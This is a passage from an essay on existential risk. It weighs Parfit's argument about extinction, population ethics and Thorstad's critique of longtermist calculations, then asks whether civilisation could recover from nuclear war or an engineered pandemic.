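The remaining argument is that a permanent loss is far larger than a recoverable one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

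His argument has roughly these steps.

1. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.
2. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, so most of the possible future would remain.
3. Extinction would remove all of it.
4. The value of that future counts, and it is far greater than the value of what the 99% war destroys.

Parfit wrote that if the possible history of civilisation were a single day, what has happened so far would take only a fraction of a second.

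Counting only deaths gives the opposite result. In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills 80 million more, so the first step is 99 times as large as the last. If the total war's toll also includes the 10^16 future lives that Bostrom estimates are possible, the last step is more than a million times as large as the first.

That calculation assumes that the survivors will recover. If their probability of rebuilding is r, a war that kills 99% of people destroys a share 1 − r of the future's expected value, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining share r. If we ignore the immediate deaths, killing the survivors is the greater loss only if r is above 50%. Parfit's comparison therefore can't show that nuclear war is much less serious than extinction by AGI unless recovery is likely.

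Classical utilitarians would accept Parfit's conclusion because extinction would prevent a vast sum of happiness. People who care little about that sum could also accept it if they care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, because the greatest achievements in all three probably lie in the future.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe, and extinction. They then asked those who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Only 23% of this group in a British sample, and 19% in an American sample, chose the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

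The researchers then varied the question. Among the British participants, the share rose to 47% if the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and to 50% if the question mentioned that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. It reached 77% if survival led to a very long future better than the present in every way. The sterility version had a smaller effect on the Americans, which could have been due to chance.

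Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. This neglect explains only part of the disagreement with Parfit, because about half of the British participants still disagreed after reading about the long future. Many people seem to weigh the loss of the future as heavily as Parfit does only if that future would be good as well as long.

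### Whether the unborn can lose their future

The last step of Parfit's argument depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Greaves notes that early extinction is naturally an enormous loss on this view, because it removes every later life from the sum.

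The total view implies that for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He considered limiting how much value extra people can add within any one period. Extinction would still be a very large loss under such a limit, because a billion years contains many periods. But without a matching limit on how bad suffering can be, an enormous population in which only a tiny proportion suffer could be worse than no people at all. Parfit acknowledged that he never found a theory that avoided all these problems.

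Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) defends a version on which extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse, provided that no available alternative is better still for the additional people.

Roberts is replying to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who regards extinction as the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Both think that merely possible people matter for their own sake and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But McMahan's conclusion also requires that if someone never exists, the benefit they miss counts against that outcome. Roberts instead holds that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some time.

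McMahan uses a case from Jonathan Glover in which everyone alive can take a pill that makes their lives better but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, the pill raises each person's welfare from 8 to 10, and many future people who would have had lives at level 10 never exist. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes the outcome worse. Roberts's principle implies that it does not, because everyone who exists in that outcome is better off.

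McMahan's best reply is that misery and happiness should count in the same way. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a miserable child makes the world worse because of the child's misery, so a child's happiness should count in favour of creating it. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers its loss, while the happy child suffers a loss only in the world where it never exists. The disagreement depends on whether this difference matters morally, and someone who already thinks that extinction is terrible because of the unborn will probably find it too slight to matter.

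Killing everyone would be dreadful on Roberts's view too, because the victims exist and lose the rest of their lives. But the difference in Parfit's comparison between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone would then be mainly the final 80 million deaths. Someone who holds this view would regard a war that killed 99% of humanity as almost as bad as extinction by AGI, so the comparison with nuclear weapons would remain nearly as strong.

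Permanence could still matter to such a person if it prolonged the suffering of people who do exist. Greaves expects that even people who doubt the badness of extinction would count a technologically enabled dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Parfit's non-identity problem complicates this argument, because a dictatorship would change who met and which children were born, so its later subjects would not have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the takeover made them worse off.

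Other views also conflict with the idea that survival is simply good. Some people think relieving suffering matters much more than adding happiness, and some think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its final generations. These reasons make extinction bad without counting trillions of possible lives, but they support a much weaker claim than Parfit's.

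### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the future is as valuable as the total view implies, even a very small chance of losing it may outweigh anything else. Bostrom calculated that if 10^16 future lives are possible, cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 10^8 lives.

Suppose a general proposes an attack that would kill ten million people, and claims that it would reduce existential risk by 10^−8. On Bostrom's figures, the attack would save ten times as many lives in expectation as it took. But nobody can measure a probability that small. Another general could claim, with equally little evidence, that the attack would increase the risk by 10^−8, and the same calculation would forbid it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, where a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs any ordinary consideration, including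 near-certain deaths.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has odd consequences. Suppose you can save a million people for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten million seems better, and 99% of that chance of saving a hundred million seems better still. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects this final gamble has to say which trade was a mistake, even though each one seemed like an improvement.

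Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as opponents of fanaticism, along with philosophers who appeal to aversion to risk or ambiguity. A threshold would block the general's calculation, but small risks add up. If people ignored every risk below one in a million, they could make a million separate decisions that each had a one-in-ten-million chance of ending the world, and together these would have almost a 10% chance of doing so.

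People who fear AGI can also reply that the risk they describe is not tiny. Someone who thinks a misaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone doesn't need Bostrom's multiplication to see a reason to stop it. This is a good reply if the estimate is sound, but it moves the argument from permanence to probability. On Bostrom's figures, a 1% chance that a nuclear war would permanently end civilisation also means an expected loss of 10^14 lives.

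The public appears to think that preventing human extinction should be the top priority only if extinction is fairly likely. In surveys in the United States and China, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* found that most people wanted governments to invest much more in preventing extinction but did not rank it above every other problem. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. The median participant said extinction would have to be roughly 30% likely for its prevention to deserve the very highest priority.

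### Thorstad's criticism of the sums

Thorstad grants the total view for the sake of argument but objects to the calculations. One of his criticisms is that Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to get the full benefit. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of less than about two in a million per century, but many people who make these arguments put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

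A related mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. If the risk in each century is r, the expected number of further centuries is about (1 − r)/r. Using Bostrom's figure of a billion people per century, the expected number of future lives falls sharply as r rises.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives |
|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^16 |
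| 0.1% | About 10^12 |
| 1% | About 10^11 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^9 |

Thorstad applied this to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. At the highest of their three risk estimates, the programme cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduced the risk only in the present century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

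The more likely humanity is to destroy itself later, the less of the future anyone saves by preventing one catastrophe now. So someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can assign astronomical value to preventing a catastrophe only if they also believe that the danger will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils hypothesis and doubts it.

Critics reply that the hypothesis does not have to be probable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a nearly risk-free state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after surviving the present danger. Together, these chances reduce Bostrom's 10^16 lives to 10^14, which is still about 25,000 times the figure for a constant 20% risk. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* therefore criticised Thorstad for neglecting uncertainty about which model is right, and preferred the philosopher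 Christian Tarsney's approach, which allows for a range of possible long-run risks.

The reply is fair, and a 1% chance is not so small that relying on it is fanatical. But the reply makes the value of the future depend almost entirely on a scenario that nobody knows how to estimate. Thorstad himself suggests that if earlier calculations missed several important factors, later ones may be missing others.

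Thorstad's remaining criticism is that Bostrom assumes people will keep the Earth's population at a billion, when birth rates are already below replacement in most developed countries. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. In that case, wars and famines that fall well short of extinction could have a lasting effect on the number of future people, perhaps between a tenth and a hundredth as large as the effect of extinction.

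Under this projection, killing 99% of humanity could be a greater loss than killing the remaining 1%, the reverse of Parfit's conclusion. If the survivors of a war that killed 99% also had 1.66 children per woman, the war would prevent about 99% of future births, and killing the survivors would prevent only the remaining 1%. Killing the survivors would be an enormous further loss only if the population would otherwise have recovered. It might recover if the survivors had larger families, as people did before industrialisation, and their descendants might eventually fill the Earth again.

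## Whether civilisation would recover from a large nuclear war

Nuclear war is the obvious test of the claim that harm from earlier technologies could not be permanent. The harm would be permanent if a war wrecked civilisation everywhere and the survivors then died out or never rebuilt. Whether that would happen depends on how the war affected the climate and what the survivors did next. Scientists have studied the climate effects since the 1980s, but far fewer people have studied what the survivors would do.

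### What limits the damage

A nuclear bomb destroys a limited area and can be used only once. The fire at Hiroshima burned about 13 square kilometres (Hess 2020, *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan*). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. If each warhead burned ten times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb, and no fires overlapped, the fires would cover about 1% of the world's land. Governments could burn less than that at short notice, because about 2,400 of the warheads are retired and only 4,012 are deployed with missiles and aircraft. The explosions could still kill hundreds of millions of people, because so many live in cities, but most of humanity would survive them.

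Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that global nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, nearly six times the present total. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia, which own about 86% of all warheads, are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

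So governments set the present ceiling, and they could raise it. This affects the comparison with 1945, when anyone deciding whether to stop the spread of the bomb had to consider the arsenals an arms race might produce. Those arsenals turned out to be thousands of times larger than the handful of bombs that existed then.

### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear war would threaten the people who survive the explosions only if it damaged something they all depend on. The main candidate for such damage is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the globe and crops fail. It would happen in roughly these steps.

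1. Bombs start fires across a city. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke.
2. The column carries soot upwards. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot can stay for years, and sunlight heats it so that it rises further.
3. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly, and rainfall patterns change within about two weeks.
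4. Cold and darkness ruin harvests, including those of countries that took no part in the war.
5. Governments stop exporting food, stores run out, and people starve.

The National Academies reviewed the evidence on this sequence at the request of the US Congress. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), emphasises that each step has its own uncertainties, and that these accumulate.

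In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues made the best-known estimates of the famine. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, they found that over 2 billion people could die from a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. They used a climate model to estimate how much sunlight, warmth and rain would remain, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country could produce. The table gives five of their six scenarios. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

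| War | Bombs on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
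| US–Russia, with allies and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the average temperature over cropland falls by almost 15°C at its lowest, and the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. Temperatures stay below normal for more than a decade.

These death tolls depend heavily on what people do. The researchers assumed that all international trade in food stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to live on, 1,911 calories a day, and gives everyone else nothing, because this keeps the most people alive.

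The assumption about trade makes the biggest difference. If countries shared food equally, households wasted none, and people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest war between India and Pakistan. On these figures, the 2.5 billion deaths would result from a failure to share food as well as from the cold. After the US–Russia war, there would be too little food however people shared it.

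The model also leaves out several things that could help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses, seaweed and food made from wood or natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines diets based on such foods after a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot. It also discusses uncertainty about how well industry, energy supplies and trade would still function. This is the main difficulty, because people would have to build the new food systems while the old ones were failing.

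Other omissions make the estimates too optimistic. The model does not include shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, or the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground after soot damaged the ozone layer. The ultraviolet light would harm people as well as crops. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, but this is a tiny number compared with the deaths from famine.

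The US–Russia scenario is close to the worst that present arsenals allow. In it, 4,400 bombs explode over cities, more than all countries combined now have deployed. The National Academies' largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, and their committee thought a country at war would be more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it.

### The dispute over soot

Other scientists think much less soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, studied a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. Earlier studies had assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team, at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires and found that they produced about 3.7 million tonnes, most of which stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather could remove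 it. The effect on global temperature was small and distinguishable from natural variation only in the first five years. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

They also ran their climate model with the older assumption that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach a height of about 9 to 13 kilometres, and got effects similar to those in earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about what soot would do at that height, but disagree about how much of it the fires would lift there.

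According to Hess, Alan Robock and colleagues, who defend the higher estimates, objected that Reisner's team had modelled the wrong kind of city, using data from a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, with about 0.9 grams of burnable material per square centimetre. A firestorm needs about 4 grams, and estimates for the 50 leading urban targets in India and Pakistan range from about 13 to 95 grams. The simulated air was also dry and stable, which could have stopped the smoke from rising. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, whereas the firestorms of the Second World War burned for hours.

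Reisner's team then repeated the simulation with more fuel. With 4 grams per square centimetre, the fires produced about twice as much soot. With 72 grams, they produced only about six times as much, because dense fires run short of oxygen. The team said its original soot figure was probably 10 to 100 times too high, because it had assumed that all the burned fuel turned into soot. It expected concrete buildings to collapse into rubble that would smoulder rather than feed a firestorm.

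These adjustments are larger than the difference they are supposed to settle. Six times 3.7 million tonnes is about 22 million tonnes, more than four times the figure that Reisner's team set out to criticise. Dividing the 22 million tonnes by 10 gives about 2 million, and dividing by 100 gives about 0.2 million. Measurements of real smoke would narrow the range, but nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, according to *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture at Stanford University by Brian Toon, one of the scientists behind the higher estimates.

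The low estimate is also for a small war. It assumes a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, with a combined yield of 1.5 megatons. The combined yield in the US–Russia scenario is 440 megatons, almost 300 times as much. Reisner's result is evidence against a global famine after a limited regional war, but it is much weaker evidence about a large war, the case that matters most here. It also does not directly contradict the estimate of over 2 billion deaths, which is for a war with more and larger bombs.

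The National Academies did no modelling of their own and did not choose between the two sides. Their committee found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people would respond, the first and last steps in the sequence. It recommended that several groups of modellers run the same scenarios and compare results. By October 2026 no federal agency had set up a research programme, according to CISAC. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) mentions that a United Nations scientific panel is also updating the assessment of nuclear war's effects.

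According to the National Academies' review, a nuclear war could bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. Soot falling on ice and changes in how heat reaches the poles could start a feedback in which spreading ice reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet and spreads the ice further. The review gives no probability for this, but people who expect survivors to endure only about ten bad years are assuming it would not happen.

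Civilisation might also collapse without a severe nuclear winter. The political scientist Nick Ritchie argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) that even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures that spread through food, water, energy, trade and finance, because companies and governments have built these systems for efficiency rather than resilience. Such a collapse would leave far more people alive to repair the damage than a severe nuclear winter would.

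### Whether the survivors would die out

In the famine model's highest estimate, 5.3 billion people would be left without food, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. If the 360 million people killed by the explosions were all in addition to those 5.3 billion, about a billion people would remain. That is far from extinction, but the toll could be higher. According to CISAC, estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth, and the deaths from environmental changes are difficult to predict.

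In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Luisa Rodriguez asked what would happen after death tolls like this one and far worse. She defined collapse as almost all of the world's industrial farming, power, water, transport, communications and government ceasing to work at once for more than six months. She considered three cases and assumed that collapse follows in each.

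| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same or worse, possibly with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

The US–Russia famine falls between her first two cases in deaths, though its climate is that of the second.

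Rodriguez doubts that the death of half the population would bring down these systems everywhere. Most of the experts she spoke to agreed, but some thought collapse was likely at that death toll or even a lower one, because modern supply chains are so interdependent. If the systems did collapse, she expects survivors to live for one to ten years on food and goods left in shops and warehouses. In that time they could learn to farm, fish and purify water. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of the surviving farmers could carry on, they would very probably number more than 50 million.

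Learning these skills would be hard. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than a hundred well-equipped explorers died in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit had lived for generations. Explorers also starved in Australia and Florida, where food was easier to find. They failed because they lacked local knowledge, and many city-dwellers would fail for the same reason. But humanity would survive even if only a small proportion of people succeeded. Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population that could sustain itself genetically is between 100 and 1,000 people. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from a group of about 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

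Her other main reason is that survivors would be scattered. If there are k separate groups, each with an independent chance d of dying out, the chance that they all do is d to the power k. If 8 million survivors were split into 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it rises to 45%, but it is hard to believe that a group that large would almost certainly die out.

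Her third case has a tenth as many survivors, enough for only 80 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of failing, the chance of extinction would again be 45%. If each had a 90% chance of failing, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 4,600. The result is therefore very sensitive to a typical group's chance of failure, which nobody knows.

The calculation is also sensitive to its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would affect every continent at once. If there were a 5% chance that something would kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that any such correlation makes her calculation too optimistic, but replies that the effects would still vary from place to place. The famine model supports her, since Australia could grow enough wheat to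 feed itself even in the largest war, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries.

The third case leaves little margin for survival. Rodriguez expects natural disasters over the following decades to reduce the number of survivors, probably to tens of thousands. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not if a catastrophe left somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive. She is unsure whether she has underestimated the later disasters, and whether small groups might avoid one another for fear of disease and become too small to last.

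Her work is exploratory, as she says. She spent five to ten hours on how people would survive without modern food, water and power, relying on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. But if the famine model is roughly right, her conclusion about nuclear war does not depend on precise estimates. About a billion people survive in the model. Some 99.99% of them would have to die to leave 100,000, which is still more than the number at which she thinks extinction would become more likely than not.

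### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Recovery requires more than avoiding extinction. Rodriguez did not estimate the chance that survivors would stagnate indefinitely, or that a second disaster would wipe them out centuries later. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which Bostrom calls an "unrecovered collapse", could destroy nearly as much of the future's value as extinction.

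The historical evidence that survivors could recover is stronger for farming than for industry. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, so survivors who lost it would probably invent it again. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and other countries copied it. One case is weak evidence about whether survivors would industrialise again, because the first industrialisation might have been nearly inevitable within a few centuries or might have needed unusual luck.

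Survivors trying to industrialise again would also have less easily mined coal. Early industry ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have already burned much of it. Survivors might then be unable to power the machines they would need to reach the deeper coal and oil. This is the most serious of the physical obstacles, because new coal and oil would not form on any timescale that matters to a human society. It may not prevent industrialisation, though, because large surface mines still hold coal, rivers can turn mills and generators, and Brazilian ironworks still use charcoal. Survivors could also salvage refined steel, copper and aluminium from the ruins, whereas the first industrialists had to extract their metals from ore. A second industrial revolution therefore seems more likely than not, though it would be slower and more expensive.

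Lost knowledge would matter most after an extreme death toll. If one person in ten thousand survived at random, a profession with 10,000 members would have one member left on average, and many smaller professions would have none. Books and machines would survive in far greater numbers than experts, and an observant person could learn from even a broken generator that generators are possible. If a billion people survived, they would include members of almost every profession, except those concentrated in a few destroyed cities.

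A simple calculation shows how low the chance of rebuilding would have to be. Suppose that in each thousand years the survivors have a small chance s of rebuilding an industrial civilisation and a small chance h of dying out. The chance that they rebuild first is about

s / (s + h)

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes had been as high as 1% per millennium, they would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so 1% is a pessimistic figure. At that level of risk, survivors with a 10% chance of rebuilding civilisation in each millennium would have about a 91% chance of eventually succeeding. If their chance of rebuilding were also 1% per millennium, their chance of eventually succeeding would be 50%.

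In the earlier worked example, a war counted as existential if the chance of recovery was below about 56%. With h at 1%, that would require s to be below about 1.25% per millennium. The expected wait for industry to return would then be about 80,000 years, even though survivors would know it was possible and have its remains all around them. A permanent obstacle such as missing fuel might cause such a long delay, but slow progress by itself probably would not.

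This calculation also assumes that industry disappears everywhere. After a war in the northern hemisphere, some southern countries might keep their power stations, universities and governments. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter, including a worst case in which all its trade stopped, even with Australia. A country in that position might run out of fuel and spare parts, but repairing a modern economy would be much easier than developing one from scratch.

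### Whether the new world would be worse

A civilisation could regain its technology and still lose much of its future if it rebuilt under worse values. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill have both suggested this is a real danger. A nuclear war could destroy many existing democracies. Democracy may have been partly a historical accident, so a civilisation starting again might not develop it. MacAskill also expects people who have lived through a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded.

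A study on an online forum found these arguments too confident. It predicts that democracies would survive a nuclear winter better than other states, which is plausible if Australia and New Zealand are among the countries least affected. To test whether democracy was an accident, the study used an AI model to list 74 major civilisations and judge how democratic each was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. This gave about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois in North America and Tlaxcala in Mexico. If several dozen separate societies emerged from a collapse, at least one might therefore be expected to develop some form of democracy.

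That is weak evidence, as the author admits. The number of origins depends on how democratic a society must be to qualify, and the author checked only the borderline cases by hand. Four origins in thousands of years also fit the view that democracy is rare. The author concludes that a rebuilt civilisation would probably be democratic at some point, but perhaps less so on average than the present world, which is unusually democratic by historical standards. The author also expects that civilisation's values on trust and cooperation to be about as good as today's.

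The author points out that a nuclear war might make the world more vulnerable to a global dictatorship. It might also leave harsher people in charge when someone builds AGI, which could lock in their values even if those values would otherwise have improved eventually. The lasting harm would then come from AGI, but the war would have helped to cause it. A defender of the irreversibility criterion cannot attribute that harm to AGI alone, because without the war better people might have built AGI.

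### A survivable war that happens again

Even if civilisation could recover from any single nuclear war, it might not recover from a long series of them. Two quantitative models put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, according to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of emergency food. If that chance stayed constant, the chance of a century without such a war would be 0.99^100, or 37%. If civilisation also could not recover from one in twenty of these wars, the yearly chance of a permanent loss would be 0.05%.

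| Period | Chance of no nuclear war | Chance of a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100 years | 37% | 5% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 39% |
| 10,000 years | Almost none | 99% |

The one-in-twenty figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a technology could end civilisation even if it is unlikely to do so on any one occasion.

The table uses the same yearly chance of war even just after a war, though the survivors would first have to rebuild their arsenals. If every war were followed by 200 years without nuclear weapons, the chance of a permanent loss within 1,000 years would fall from 39% to about 17%. Later wars might also be smaller. But each recovery would use up more of the easily reached fuel and metal, so the chance of rebuilding might fall from one war to the next.

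More importantly, the risk need not stay constant. If people halved the yearly chance of war every fifty years, the total chance of permanent loss would never exceed about 4%. So the argument from repeated wars depends on whether humanity eventually learns to control nuclear weapons. Thorstad raises the same question about the Time of Perils, and the years since 1945 are too few to answer it.

### How far the second claim holds for nuclear weapons

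The second of the four claims, that the harm from earlier technologies could not be permanent, is false for nuclear weapons if taken literally. The number of warheads limits how much a war can destroy, but not how long the consequences last. That depends on the climate, the fuel and knowledge that remain, and what the survivors do. None of these guarantees a recovery, and an arms race could raise the limit on destruction.

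It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that one war fought with today's weapons would probably not end civilisation for good. To do that, a war would have to cause a worldwide collapse, and also either kill nearly all of the roughly one billion people who survive the largest war in the famine model or prevent their descendants from rebuilding for tens of thousands of years. The case against direct extinction is fairly strong, unless the famine model is far too optimistic. The case for rebuilding is weaker because it relies on arguments about a situation that has never occurred. A reasonable estimate of the chance of failing to rebuild could be well above the 5% used in the examples.

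Under the weaker version, the critic can still use nuclear weapons in the reductio. If war has a 1% chance of happening each year and a one-in-twenty chance of causing permanent loss, the spread of the bomb carries about a 5% risk of such loss per century. Bostrom's arithmetic would make that risk enormously important, and arsenals as large as those of 1986 might increase it. Someone who rejects an atomic ultimatum in 1946 but supports stopping AGI developers by force therefore cannot rely on permanence alone. They have to argue that the loss from AGI is much more probable, or that force would work better against AGI.

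## Whether an engineered pandemic could cause permanent loss

The number of warheads limits the direct destruction in a nuclear war, because each explodes only once. A pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease) has no such limit, because it copies itself in the people it infects. Every historical plague spread from a single infected person, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

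If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a billion new cases in the thirtieth round of infection. Starting with 1,000 cases would bring the pandemic to the same size about ten rounds sooner. The amount released therefore affects how soon a pandemic becomes large, but hardly affects how large it can become. Any limit on the harm must come from the people the disease never reaches, the people who survive it, and what everyone does to avoid it.

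Past epidemics have killed very different shares of the populations they struck. According to *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), COVID-19 had killed perhaps 20 million people by the end of 2022, or about 0.25% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5%. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives losses of 86% for the Massachusett, 95% for the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% for the Western Abenaki.

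The American epidemics are an imperfect guide to what one new disease could do. Several diseases arrived together among people with no immunity to any of them, and war and forced labour added to the deaths. Colonists then took the land, so the survivors could not rebuild undisturbed. Survivors of a worldwide pandemic would not face conquerors from an unaffected continent, but they could not get help from one either.

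### What limits a pathogen

If a disease infects a share a of humanity and kills a share f of the people it infects, the share who survive is

1 − af

The table applies this to a world of eight billion people, ignoring any deaths from hunger or disorder.

| Share infected | Share of infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 5.7 billion |
| 95% | 100% | 400 million |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 16 million |
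| 99.999% | 100% | 80,000 |

Only the last row falls within the range of 8,000 to 80,000 survivors at which Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not. To leave so few survivors, a disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill almost everyone it infected. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that each of these traits exists separately. Chickenpox can infect over 95% of a population, and rabies kills nearly everyone who goes without treatment, but no known disease does both.

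An engineered pandemic would have difficulty both reaching everyone and killing everyone it infected. Some people live in remote places that a disease might never reach. Immune systems vary, and a few people may have a rare genetic resistance. If only one person in a thousand survived infection, a disease that infected everyone would still leave about eight million people alive.

People also change their behaviour, which can slow an outbreak. Gopal and colleagues estimate that each person infected with the original COVID-19 virus passed it to about 2.79 others when nobody was immune. If people cut their risky contacts by more than about 64%, each case would lead to fewer than one new case and the outbreak would shrink. A visibly deadlier disease would give people a stronger reason to stay at home. But if each case led to 5.5 others, they would have to cut those contacts by about 82% to shrink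 the outbreak, which is hard for anyone who has to go out to work.

Medicine also helps, but often too slowly. COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021, but took 586 days to reach a billion people. The Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. The United States aims to have vaccines widely available within 130 days of identifying a new pathogen. Even vaccines that met this target would arrive too late for a disease that spread as fast as Omicron.

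Evolution may also favour milder diseases, because a pathogen that quickly kills or disables people has less opportunity to spread. This is only a tendency, since smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected and still spread easily. Gopal and colleagues mention a highly contagious rabbit virus that kills 80–100% of adult rabbits, though young rabbits can carry it without symptoms and the species has survived. Evolution would also be a weaker safeguard against a pathogen deliberately made to be deadly, which might do its damage before a milder form replaced it.

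ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes how it could happen. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. One was the extinction of a rat that lived only on Christmas Island, whereas humans have the advantage of living on every continent.

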